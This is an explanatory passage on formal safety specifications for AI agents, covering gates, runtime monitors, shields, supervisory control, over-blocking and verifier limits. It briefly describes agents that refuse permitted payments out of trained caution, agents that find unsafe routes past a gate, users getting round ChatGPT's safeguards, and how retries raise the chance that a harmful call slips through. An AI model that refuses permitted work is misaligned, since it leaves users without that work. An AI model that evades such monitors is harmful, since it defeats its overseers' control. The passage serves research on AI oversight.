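# Strictness and usefulness in formal safety specifications for open-ended AI tasks

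## What a formal safety specification is and what it can guarantee

A formal safety specification is a mathematically precise statement of which behaviours or outcomes of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers routinely write such specifications for automatic controllers, for example to limit the chance that a robot hits something or to keep a drone inside a safe region. Because the specification is exact, a program can check definitively whether a given behaviour satisfies it, and engineers can sometimes prove in advance that a system always will. According to *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model has some probability of correctly interpreting a requirement written in ordinary language, but nobody can verify compliance until someone translates the requirement into symbols.

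A specification strict enough to exclude every harm may also rule out most of the work people want from the system, and loosening it to permit that work may allow some harm. This problem is often manageable for a machine with one fixed job. It is much harder for open-ended tasks, because nobody can list the acceptable steps before the request arrives.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a system for verifying the plans of LLM agents, which are large language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a mail client or a payment service. The paper treats a run as a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of tool calls with the arguments and result of each, and a specification as a logical formula about trajectories. For example, a formula might require a login before any access to customer data. A run conforms if its trajectory satisfies every formula and each call meets the precondition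 attached to its tool.

### World model, specification and verifier

Whether a sequence of tool calls harms anyone usually depends on what happens afterwards, which a formula about the calls alone cannot express. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a framework that includes these consequences. They use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee based on more than tests. They criticise tests because testers can miss things. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

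One of the framework's three parts is the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Formally, it is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system will observe. Modellers often do not know the odds, so the set lets them include several distributions without deciding which is correct. The guarantee must then hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and in a form that others can inspect.

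The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The number could be the probability that the policy causes no collision in that model. The third part, the verifier, computes or bounds this number. A system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range. The paper argues that society should ideally set this range by collective deliberation.

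Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ordinary testing and automated attacks are at the lower levels. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure; a formal proof is the case where that bound is zero. Level 10 also requires that a human can read and check the proof.

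### What a guarantee relative to a model is worth

Even a proof at level 10 is about the world model, and it applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. Suppose a policy is proved to meet its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the policy will then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound falls as the task gets longer. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000.

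The model does not have to be exact, though. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay in defence of the framework, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction can be true without giving the exact temperature, and it is enough if the specification concerns overheating. Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and some things that could not.

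Over-approximation allows a check to be sound, meaning that it never passes a harmful behaviour. A complete check would also pass every harmless behaviour. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI ask for soundness and are willing to give up completeness. But a sound verifier and an over-approximate world model do not protect against a harm that the specification leaves out, because the proof, though correct, shows only that the system meets the specification as written.

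### How a gate applies a specification

A verifier can examine a whole policy before deployment. It can also serve as a gate while the system is running, checking each proposed action against the specification and blocking any that does not conform. The powerful system then never acts on the world directly.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, built a programme on the idea under David Dalrymple. ARIA (2024) described a "gatekeeper" that would keep AI agents within agreed guardrails in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA has since changed the programme's emphasis. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* presents the case for deploying powerful AI only behind gatekeepers as the original thesis, from which ARIA's thinking has evolved. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now aims to use fleets of AI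 agents to model and verify critical systems.

The mechanism is much older. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. For example, a monitor can enforce a policy against sending messages after reading a file. It starts in a "no file read" state, which allows every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a state that has no transition for a send. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it before the message leaves. This works only if the monitor sees every relevant step and the program cannot tamper with the monitor. The definition of "send" must also cover every way a message can get out, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the program.

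Gates for LLM agents work the same way, though their response is often milder than halting. The gate in *MENTOR* (2026) executes safe tool calls and answers the others with advice, which either names a call the agent must make first or supplies corrected arguments. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if the trajectory has complied so far and its gate releases a tool call, the trajectory still complies afterwards. If the gate finds no compliant call within a set number of attempts, it issues an error call that has no effect, so the trajectory remains compliant but the user's task doesn't progress.

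### Safety, liveness and the system that does nothing

The proof is still correct in that case. It concerns a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Computer scientists have distinguished safety properties from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, since Leslie Lamport described both in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats a property P as a set of infinite executions, each a sequence of states.

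P is a safety property if every execution σ that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy P. In symbols, if σ is not in P, there is a step i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. For example, "the assistant never spends more than £500" is a safety property. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. "The assistant eventually books the flight" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement expressed as a set of executions can be split into a part about what must not happen and a part about what must eventually happen.

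Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly, to mean the most important requirements of correct behaviour. A specification in their framework can therefore require results as well as forbid damage. For a program that translates code from one language to another, their example specification requires the new code to be equivalent to the old and to lack certain classes of security flaw.

Doing nothing often satisfies a specification that only forbids behavior. Lamport gives the standard example in *Session 9 Liveness*. Mutual exclusion requires that two processes never simultaneously be in their critical sections, the stretches of code reserved for one process at a time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially meets this requirement. Likewise, an agent that never calls a tool will never leak a file.

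Schneider concluded that a gate, meaning a monitor that can only stop a program, can enforce only safety properties. Ruling out further executions never violates a safety property, so any stricter policy also enforces the looser one, even a policy that permits no execution at all. Schneider's example is a rule that a seller, once paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but it cannot make the seller deliver, and a seller who stops after being paid has not broken the rule. A designer who considers only the safety property will therefore see no drawback to a stricter policy, because the formula does not include the lost work.

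An idle system can violate a safety property, such as "respond within 100 milliseconds." This is a safety property because a finite stretch of execution is enough to show a violation. The newsletter Computer Things uses this example, yet its *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) states that an idle system satisfies all safety properties, which is too strong. Schneider observed that a monitor cannot enforce such a real-time limit by halting the program, because the clock keeps running.

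A car that stops in a live motorway lane may cause the collision its specification was meant to exclude, so stopping is not a safe default. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller mid-journey, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. An assistant that declines to send an email can usually just wait, but a gate in a moving car needs a safe action to fall back on, and someone has to specify that action too.

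### Levels of specification

How much a specification can cover depends on how people produce it. Dalrymple and colleagues order the possibilities by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no safety specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges assesses the system by their own intuitions and preferences.
- Level 2: the specification is in natural language, and a black-box AI system interprets it.
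- Level 3: people write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
- Level 4: the specification is a logical formula at the top level, but neural networks supply the link between some human concepts and physical states.
- Level 5: AI synthesises the specification from parts, and humans audit all of them.
- Level 6: people write comprehensive specifications by hand, with substantial effort.
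- Level 7: the specification completely encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts.

The specification has the exact form that a proof needs only at level 3 and above, and level 4 has it with a reservation. A formula about pedestrians may be correct while the network that decides what counts as a pedestrian makes mistakes, and those mistakes carry over into the proof. Current gates can have the same weakness. *MENTOR* states its rules in logic, but a language model must first translate the task and some of the tool outputs into the events that the rules mention.

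Level 3 is familiar engineering, and Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate routine practice with examples of this limited kind: collision avoidance, controllers that stay in a safe region, and security properties of particular devices. They write that specifications become "increasingly difficult" to create as systems operate in more general and open-ended settings. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who receives it and on many other facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model.

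One could require instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which is hard with a black-box model. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Rules against lying or in favour of following instructions would probably run into similar trouble. Critics doubt that anyone can specify safety in an open environment at all. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach but concedes that it is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains.

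Language models often make mistakes when they write even a narrow requirement in formal terms. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary sentences into a formal planning language. Between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

### Two ways to be wrong

A specification can fail by allowing a trajectory that hurts someone, or by excluding harmless trajectories that a legitimate task needs. Designers who worry more about the first failure can choose what Dalrymple and colleagues call "conservative" predicates, conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary. One example is to require that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. This condition would rule out a great deal of damage, but it would also rule out most of the work people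 want an agent to do.

A system can make both errors at once. Dantas and colleagues review a study of agents that handle transactions with tools, in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one result in a narrow domain, and the reviewers call for replication. But they also found no approach among the 38 studies that combined soundness with completeness, scalability, a firm link between symbols and meaning, and preserved usefulness. How to count each error, and how low it has to be, depends on the application. It remains in dispute whether one specification can keep both errors acceptably low for an open-ended task.

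## How strictness and usefulness are measured

Sets of trajectories give both errors an exact definition. Take one task, and let T contain every trajectory the agent could produce while working on it. Three parts of T matter:

- H, the harmful trajectories.
- A, the appropriate trajectories, which accomplish the task without harm.
- P, the trajectories that the specification permits.

A and H do not overlap, but together they do not cover all of T. For example, an agent that opens the wrong folder and then stops has harmed nobody and has not done the job either.

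Let S = T \ H be the set of harmless trajectories. The harm that a specification admits is P \ S, the set of permitted trajectories that are harmful. A sound specification makes this set empty. Conservatism is S \ P, the set of harmless trajectories that the specification forbids, including those that would not have helped anyone. Over-blocking is A \ P, the subset of these that could have done the task.

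A capable agent can sometimes complete a task even when the specification over-blocks. If the specification forbids nine appropriate trajectories and permits a tenth, the agent can take the tenth. The task becomes impossible only when P contains no appropriate trajectory. Usefulness, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, therefore depends on both the specification and how well the agent finds permitted trajectories.

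A specification with permitted set P₂ is more permissive than one with permitted set P₁ if P₂ contains everything in P₁ and something more (P₁ ⊂ P₂). Enlarging the permitted set can never reduce the harm admitted or increase over-blocking, which is the exact form of the tradeoff. But many pairs of specifications cannot be ordered this way. "No emails to outsiders" and "no emails after six o'clock" each permit something the other forbids, so neither is stricter. A refined specification may likewise be neither stricter nor looser than the old one, because it can drop some harmful trajectories while adding some appropriate ones.

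### Three rules for one refund

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that enforces a separate policy for each request. It uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The assistant has one tool that lists past transactions and another, send_money, that makes payments. If the records show that Ana paid the user £40, an appropriate trajectory looks up the payment and sends Ana £40, while a harmful one sends money to a thief.

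| Rule | Harm admitted | Appropriate trajectories forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid send_money | No wrong payments | All of them |
| Allow send_money | Any amount to any account | None |
| Allow send_money only for a payer and amount found in last week's records | Wrong payments that happen to match the records | Few or none |

The ban is the strictest of the three rules, followed by the rule based on the records and then the blanket permission, and each rule permits everything that the stricter ones permit. The rule based on the records keeps nearly all of the ban's safety and nearly all of the blanket permission's usefulness because it depends on what has already happened in the run. The agent learns the right payee and amount only by reading the records, so a rule written in advance about single calls could not have named them.

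The rule can still allow wrong refunds and block correct ones. If Ben paid £90 in the same week, a rule that checks payee and amount separately will let the agent send £90 to Ana. Checking them as a pair prevents this, but the agent could still refund Ben when the user meant Ana. Unless the rule also limits the number of payments, Ana could receive her £40 ten times. And if Ana and the user agreed to keep back a £2 fee, the rule blocks the correct refund of £38.

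### The most permissive safe controller

Given a model of what can happen and a definition of harm, one can ask for a controller that forbids only what it must to prevent harm. In the 1980s, control engineers worked out when such a controller exists. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied processes that produce events one at a time. In a factory, for example, a machine may start a job, finish it or break down. Their controller, called a supervisor, watches the events so far and decides which events to allow next. It cannot block some events, such as breakdowns, and it cannot force any event to happen.

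They reduced the design of a supervisor to finding the largest "controllable" set of event sequences within the legal ones. A set is controllable if an event the supervisor cannot prevent never takes a permitted sequence out of the set. In symbols, if w is a permitted beginning, u is an uncontrollable event, and the process can produce wu, then wu must also be permitted.

There is only one largest set of sequences that is both legal and controllable. Merging any two such sets gives another legal set. The merged set is also controllable, because every permitted beginning came from one of the two original sets, and an uncontrollable event keeps it inside that set. Merging all the legal, controllable sets therefore gives one that contains every other. If it is empty, no supervisor can keep the process legal.

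In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham apply this to a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. The supervisor can shut every door but one. It must keep the animals from ever being in the same room and ensure that both can always return to their starting rooms, while giving them as much freedom as possible. In the solution, either animal may leave its starting room first. If the cat leaves, the mouse stays locked in and the cat may roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the cat stays locked in and the mouse may use only the three rooms from which it can get back.

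The requirement that the animals can return is needed because a system that does nothing can satisfy rules that only forbid actions. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) explain in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* that the standard problem therefore also requires the supervisor to be as permissive as possible, and every state the process can reach to have a path to a state that counts as a finished task.

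*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a small component, the shield, that is attached to the output of a complicated hardware design. One example is a traffic-light controller for the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light, and both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A circuit that always shows red on both roads would satisfy these rules. Bloem and colleagues exclude it by requiring "minimum interference", which means that the shield changes an output only when the output would break a rule, and then as little as possible.

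Unlike Schneider's monitors, a shield of this kind cannot halt the system, because a traffic light has to show something at every moment. The shield has to replace a forbidden output with a safe one, and there may be several. If the controller gives both roads a green light, the shield can turn either light red, or both. The set of safe outputs is fixed, but the designer still has to decide how the shield chooses among them.

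*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards.

### The algorithm, worked on a file deletion

For a finite model, the calculation works backwards from harm:

1. Mark every harmful state as bad.
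2. Mark every state from which the controller can no longer prevent harm. These are the states where an uncontrollable event may lead to a bad state, and the states where every action open to the system may do so.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow every action that can lead only to unmarked states.

The procedure must stop, because it only adds to the set of bad states and the model is finite. If B is the final set, an action a is allowed in state x exactly when every possible result of taking a in x lies outside B. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, describe the answer as a largest fixpoint, the largest set of sequences that another pass would leave unchanged.

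Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a large folder from a laptop but wants the data to remain recoverable. The model has six states, and the agent can also wait in any of them.

| State | What can happen next | When the algorithm marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent backs up the folder, or deletes it without a backup | Never |
| Backed up | The agent deletes the folder | Never |
| Deleted with backup | The agent reports that it has finished | Never |
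| Deleted without backup | The operating system may overwrite the freed disk space | First pass |
| Data lost | Nothing | At the outset |
| Done | Nothing | Never |

Only "data lost" is harmful in itself. On the first pass, the algorithm also marks "deleted without backup", because the agent cannot stop the operating system from overwriting the space. On the second pass, it examines "start", where deleting leads to a marked state. But the agent controls that action and has a safe alternative, so "start" stays unmarked. The second pass marks nothing, so the procedure ends. The resulting controller forbids deletion at the start and allows it once a backup exists.

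The simpler rule "never delete" is also sound. The model is small enough to count the safe trajectories that each rule excludes. Ignoring waiting, it has six trajectories, including those that stop partway, and one of them ends in data loss.

| Rule | Trajectories permitted | Harmful ones permitted | Harmless ones forbidden | Can the agent finish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
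| Most permissive safe controller | 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Never delete | 2 | 0 | 3 | No |

Both safe rules prevent the loss, but under "never delete" the agent can make a backup and then has nothing useful to do.

Even the most permissive controller forbids one harmless trajectory, in which the agent deletes the folder without a backup and the operating system happens not to overwrite the space. When the agent asks to delete the folder, nobody can know whether the space will be overwritten, so a safe controller has to refuse. Alshiekh and colleagues prove more generally that whenever their shield forbids an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and the observations so far, in which allowing the action would create a real chance of violating the specification whatever the learner did next.

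The guarantee of minimum interference is therefore relative to the model. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres, since 6 litres might flow in and none flow out. If the real outflow never fell below 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless, because the level would reach 98 litres at most. The shield would still forbid it. With a more accurate model, the shield would allow more under the same specification.

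### When no single answer is best

The uniqueness argument assumes that the supervisor sees every event, but not that the model is finite. Ramadge and Wonham allow infinitely many states, and finiteness matters only for the calculation. For a process with m states and a legal behaviour described with n states, their procedure converges after at most mn passes. However, the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, so the calculation can be impractical even for a finite model.

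With partial observation, there may be no unique answer. Suppose that a laptop has a backup of the folder, and that a cleanup job may delete old backups. The gate can permit or forbid the cleanup, but it cannot observe when the job runs. Losing one copy is harmless, but losing both is a disaster. A gate that observed everything would permit both deletions until one happened, then forbid the other. This gate cannot do that, because the backup may already be gone when the agent asks to delete the folder. It can permit the cleanup and forbid deleting the folder, or do the reverse. Each choice is safe, but permitting anything more would make it unsafe. Neither choice contains the other, so both are maximal and there is no best one. The merging argument fails because combining the two rules safely would require information that the gate lacks.

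As a compromise for such cases, Ramadge and Wonham suggest considering only sets of sequences for which the observed events alone always determine whether a sequence belongs to the set. There is a largest safe set of this kind, although it may be smaller than other safe sets. In their example, two vehicles travel on a one-way track with four sections, and the detectors miss one of the crossings between sections. The computed supervisor holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that supervisory control is computationally easy with perfect observation but intractable in general without it. Agents that work through email, web pages and other people's software nearly always have only partial observation.

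Ehlers and colleagues show that a unique most permissive controller exists if the agent must always be able to finish, but may not exist if the agent must eventually finish, even when the supervisor sees everything. For example, an agent might be allowed to check its backup repeatedly before deleting a folder. A limit of ten checks ensures that it deletes the folder, and so does a limit of eleven, which is more permissive. Any limit can be raised in this way, but removing it would let the agent keep checking forever and never delete the folder. Designers who write the result they want into the specification therefore have to choose a limit themselves, since no calculation will give them a most permissive one.

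### How over-blocking compounds

Over-blocking that looks negligible for a single action can stop many long tasks. Suppose a gate wrongly blocks a needed action with probability p, the errors are independent, and the agent cannot retry. A task of n actions then avoids a false block with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a false-block rate of 1%, about 61% of 50-action tasks avoid one. At 0.1%, only about 37% of 1,000-action tasks do. For 95% of tasks to avoid a false block, the gate can wrongly block about one in 1,000 actions if tasks take 50 actions, but only about one in 19,500 if they take 1,000.

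Real errors are seldom independent. A rule that misreads one bank's date format will block every refund through that bank but no others. When false blocks cluster this way, they affect fewer tasks than independent errors would at the same rate. If each task has 50 actions and an average of 1% of actions are falsely blocked, between 1% and 50% of tasks will have at least one false block, depending on how the errors are distributed across tasks. The per-action error rate is therefore a poor measure of usefulness unless evaluators also measure whole tasks.

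Retries matter at least as much. If the agent finds another permitted route after a share r of false blocks, the formula becomes (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ. Recovering from nine false blocks in ten raises the 61% to about 95%, and the 37% to about 90%. This is a reason to explain each denial, as the engine of Tiffany and colleagues does, so that the agent can correct the call. But retries also make it more likely that a harmful call gets through. If a gate has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful call, an agent that makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of getting at least one through.

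### Refusals and missing proofs

A task can also fail for reasons unrelated to the permitted set. The agent may decline to make the refund because its training makes it avoid payments. The specification already permits the payment, so loosening it would not help. Tiffany and colleagues treat this kind of failure as outside what their policies can address. If an attacker's text causes the agent to abandon the task, the agent makes no forbidden call, so the gate has nothing to block.

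A verifier can also fail to find a proof for behaviour that meets the specification. It may run out of time or memory, and for some kinds of specification no procedure can settle every case. For example, engineers may have good reason to believe that a chip design obeys a rule but be unable to prove it, because the design is too large or a supplier has not provided the source code. Rejecting the design would discard work that the specification allows. Bloem and colleagues designed shields partly for this situation, and propose attaching a shield to the design and certifying only the shield, which is much smaller. When nobody can find a proof, Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to estimate an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided that the estimate converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

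To the user, these failures look the same as conservatism because the refund doesn't arrive, but they need different repairs. An overcautious agent needs different training or instructions, a rule that forbids the agreed £38 refund needs rewriting, and a check that timed out needs a better verifier or a simpler model. Developers can tell the causes apart if their logs record whether the agent proposed the payment and whether the gate returned "forbidden" or "undecided". Running the same agent on the same tasks without the gate also helps, since the gate didn't cause refusals that occur in both runs.

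## Why a sound specification forbids some safe actions

A sound specification can forbid a harmless action for four reasons. Its language may be unable to express what makes the action harmless. Its designers may have replaced harm with something easier to measure and made the rule stricter to compensate for the difference. The world model may include dangers that never occur. Or the action may satisfy the specification, but the verifier cannot prove it. Each problem needs a different fix, and the well-known impossibility theorems of computer science apply only to the last.

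### Distinctions the language cannot express

Schneider's monitor, which stops a program from sending anything after it has read a file, blocks many harmless messages. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential salary file and then emails a colleague to confirm lunch. The rule is meant to keep salaries secret, and the email reveals nothing about them. But the rule's vocabulary contains only "read" and "send", so the monitor blocks the email.

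A larger vocabulary helps, but formulas about single trajectories still cannot express some requirements. The email reveals something about salaries if the assistant would have written a different one had the file contained different figures, and checking this requires comparing at least two trajectories. Computer scientists call a requirement on a set of trajectories a hyperproperty. Dalrymple and colleagues list hyperproperties, probabilities over time and counterfactual questions among the things that a safety specification may express and a reward function usually cannot. A designer whose language cannot express hyperproperties has to use a cruder rule that covers every possible leak.

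A specification without a world model is even more limited. It cannot describe consequences, so a rule against dangerous advice must instead forbid certain kinds of text. Policies for today's tool-using agents have similar gaps.

The remedy is a more expressive language, but formulas that rely on neural networks introduce the networks' mistakes into the proof. Hyperproperties are also harder to check because the verifier has to consider combinations of runs.

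Designers can sometimes avoid the difficult concept by specifying the whole system instead of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for an autonomous vehicle even though they cannot define correct behaviour for its object-recognition component. Similarly, designers can limit how much money may leave an account without defining what it means to read an invoice correctly.

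### Proxies for harm

Many harms have no usable definition, so designers measure something that normally accompanies them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may match people's judgements of harm well in normal situations but stop matching them when a system optimises for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, an idea Charles Goodhart introduced in 1975. It is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

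The effect depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans that pass a proxy test is harmful. A system that picks a passing plan at random does harm in 0.1% of tasks. A second system independently generates 10,000 passing plans and picks the most profitable. The probability that at least one is harmful is above 99.99%. If harmful plans are the most profitable, perhaps because they cut corners in ways the test doesn't measure, the second system will choose one almost every time. It then does harm more often because it selects atypical plans, even though the test is just as accurate on typical ones.

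Bridge design rules have a similar weakness because they rely partly on engineers wanting the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Requiring a formal proof that the design follows the rules would catch careless mistakes but not this kind of sabotage.

A proxy therefore allows harm at first, and becomes too conservative when designers tighten it to restore soundness. For example, a £100 limit on each payment, meant to prevent serious losses, still lets an agent empty a £5,000 account in 50 payments. Cutting the limit to £10 blocks most ordinary purchases, and the agent can still empty the account in 500 payments. A £300 limit on the week's total would allow a £100 purchase and cap the loss at £300 a week.

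The weekly limit is better because it measures the loss itself. Few harms are as easy to add up. In biology, for example, a rule against every viral protein that could let a virus into human cells would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

Designers can also try to learn the specification from people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that most sources of such data fit several reward functions, even with unlimited data. To be safe under all of them, a verifier would have to forbid any action that is unacceptable under even one.

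Another remedy is to give the system less reason to search. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can completely satisfy, so that it gains nothing by doing more. For example, an agent told to "find a hotel under £150" can stop at the first acceptable one, while an agent told to "find the cheapest hotel" has an incentive to examine thousands of offers, including the fraudulent ones.

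### World models that allow too much

When a world model describes people by a set of possible behaviours, the specification must hold for every behaviour in the set. A single dangerous behaviour, however unlikely, is enough to forbid an action.

A hospital robot might take two seconds to cross a corridor and be unable to stop halfway. If the model assumes people move at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, the robot may cross when nobody is within 3 metres. If the model also allows for running, at up to 5 metres per second, the robot needs 10 metres clear on each side. Even though hardly anyone runs, the robot could then wait all day in a busy corridor.

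Narrowing the set makes the robot more useful but also makes the model wrong more often. The earlier bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, shows how quickly these errors add up. Suppose someone runs past in one crossing in 1,000, and someone moves faster than 5 metres per second in one crossing in a million.

| Speeds the model allows | Clear distance needed | Guarantee for 200 crossings | For 1,000 | For 50,000 |
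|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 m/s | 3 m | 82% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| Up to 5 m/s | 10 m | 99.98% | 99.9% | 95% |

For a 99% guarantee over 1,000 crossings, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

The formula comes from multiplying the probability that the model holds at the first step by the probability that it holds at the second, given that it held at the first, and so on. For the formula to apply, ε must therefore limit the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors might all fall in different runs, and the guarantee shrinks to 1 − nε. With ε at one in 1,000, that is zero after 1,000 crossings. The true chance of avoiding harm may be much higher than either figure, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident; a runner may pass behind the robot, for example.

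Better information reduces this conservatism without weakening the guarantee. A robot that measures each person's speed can keep 3 metres from walkers and a longer distance from runners, provided the model also limits how fast a walker can speed up. A robot that crosses in one second needs only half the distance. Modellers can also mix levels of detail. For instance, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining a rigorous model of the system's own sensors with a weaker model of the people around it.

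These remedies work because the robot's contact with people is brief and physical. The readers of an email can do almost anything in response, over any length of time, so a set wide enough to cover their possible reactions includes a harmful one for nearly every message.

### Rice's theorem

No verifier can settle every case, even with a perfect specification and a perfect world model. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers whether a program ever deletes a file, but not whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which is a property of the program's text.

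The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, illustrates the connection with a short program that runs another program, X, and then calls an unsafe function. If X contains no unsafe call of its own, the unsafe function runs exactly when X stops. A verifier that could always tell whether a program calls the unsafe function could therefore tell whether any given X stops, which is impossible.

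A verifier that always gives an answer and never passes a harmful program must therefore reject infinitely many harmless ones. If it rejected only finitely many, adding them to a list of exceptions would produce a verifier that is right in every case, which is impossible. But the harmless programs it rejects may still be a tiny share of the programs people write.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a verifier could check every case. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that a neural network with an L-bit input has only 2ᴸ possible inputs, each of which could be tested. They call this decidable but intractable. A 300-bit input, which is less than 40 characters of plain text, would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

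### A program that consults its own verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, a paper they have since revised, apply the same kind of reasoning to AI systems that may answer "don't know". They define three terms:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, but any answer it gives with a probability above zero must be correct.
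- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate, whether on the strength of a proof, of tests or of both.
- A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that judges whether a program stops on every input. A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that runs A on the question of whether G stops on every input. G loops forever if A answers yes, and stops at once if A gives any other answer or abstains.

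1. Suppose A answers that G always stops. Then G loops forever, and A's answer is false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
2. Since A never gives this answer, G always stops.
3. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can follow steps 1 and 2 and conclude that G always stops. A can never tell them so.

The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes fail to finish. In that version, the program receives a purported record of A's reasoning as input and checks whether the record is genuine. The limitation also holds when running time is capped at T steps. For some program, a short proof shows that the program doesn't stop within T steps, but an accurate A has to answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for nearly T steps.

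Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to harm. The program runs A on itself to check whether it is harmless, then does something harmful if A certifies it and something harmless otherwise. If A is accurate, always finishes and does nothing harmful itself, then it never certifies the program, and the program is therefore harmless.

This is a proven case of a sound verifier rejecting a safe program, but it is an odd example of useful work being lost. The program is safe only because A does not approve it, and it would cause harm if A did. The proof does not show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show this. A person would fail in the same way on a program that asked for their verdict and did the opposite. A second AI system could easily certify G, although someone could then write a new program that consults the second system.

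### Systems that are only calibrated

The problem remains if we ask for well-judged probabilities instead of perfect accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. They require the same for "does not halt". Their program now queries A about itself many times to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. The estimate is wrong at most 1% of the time unless p is exactly one half. If A seems to answer "halts" more than half the time, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops.

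- If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1% of the time.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the estimation rarely finishes, and the program halts at most 10% of the time.
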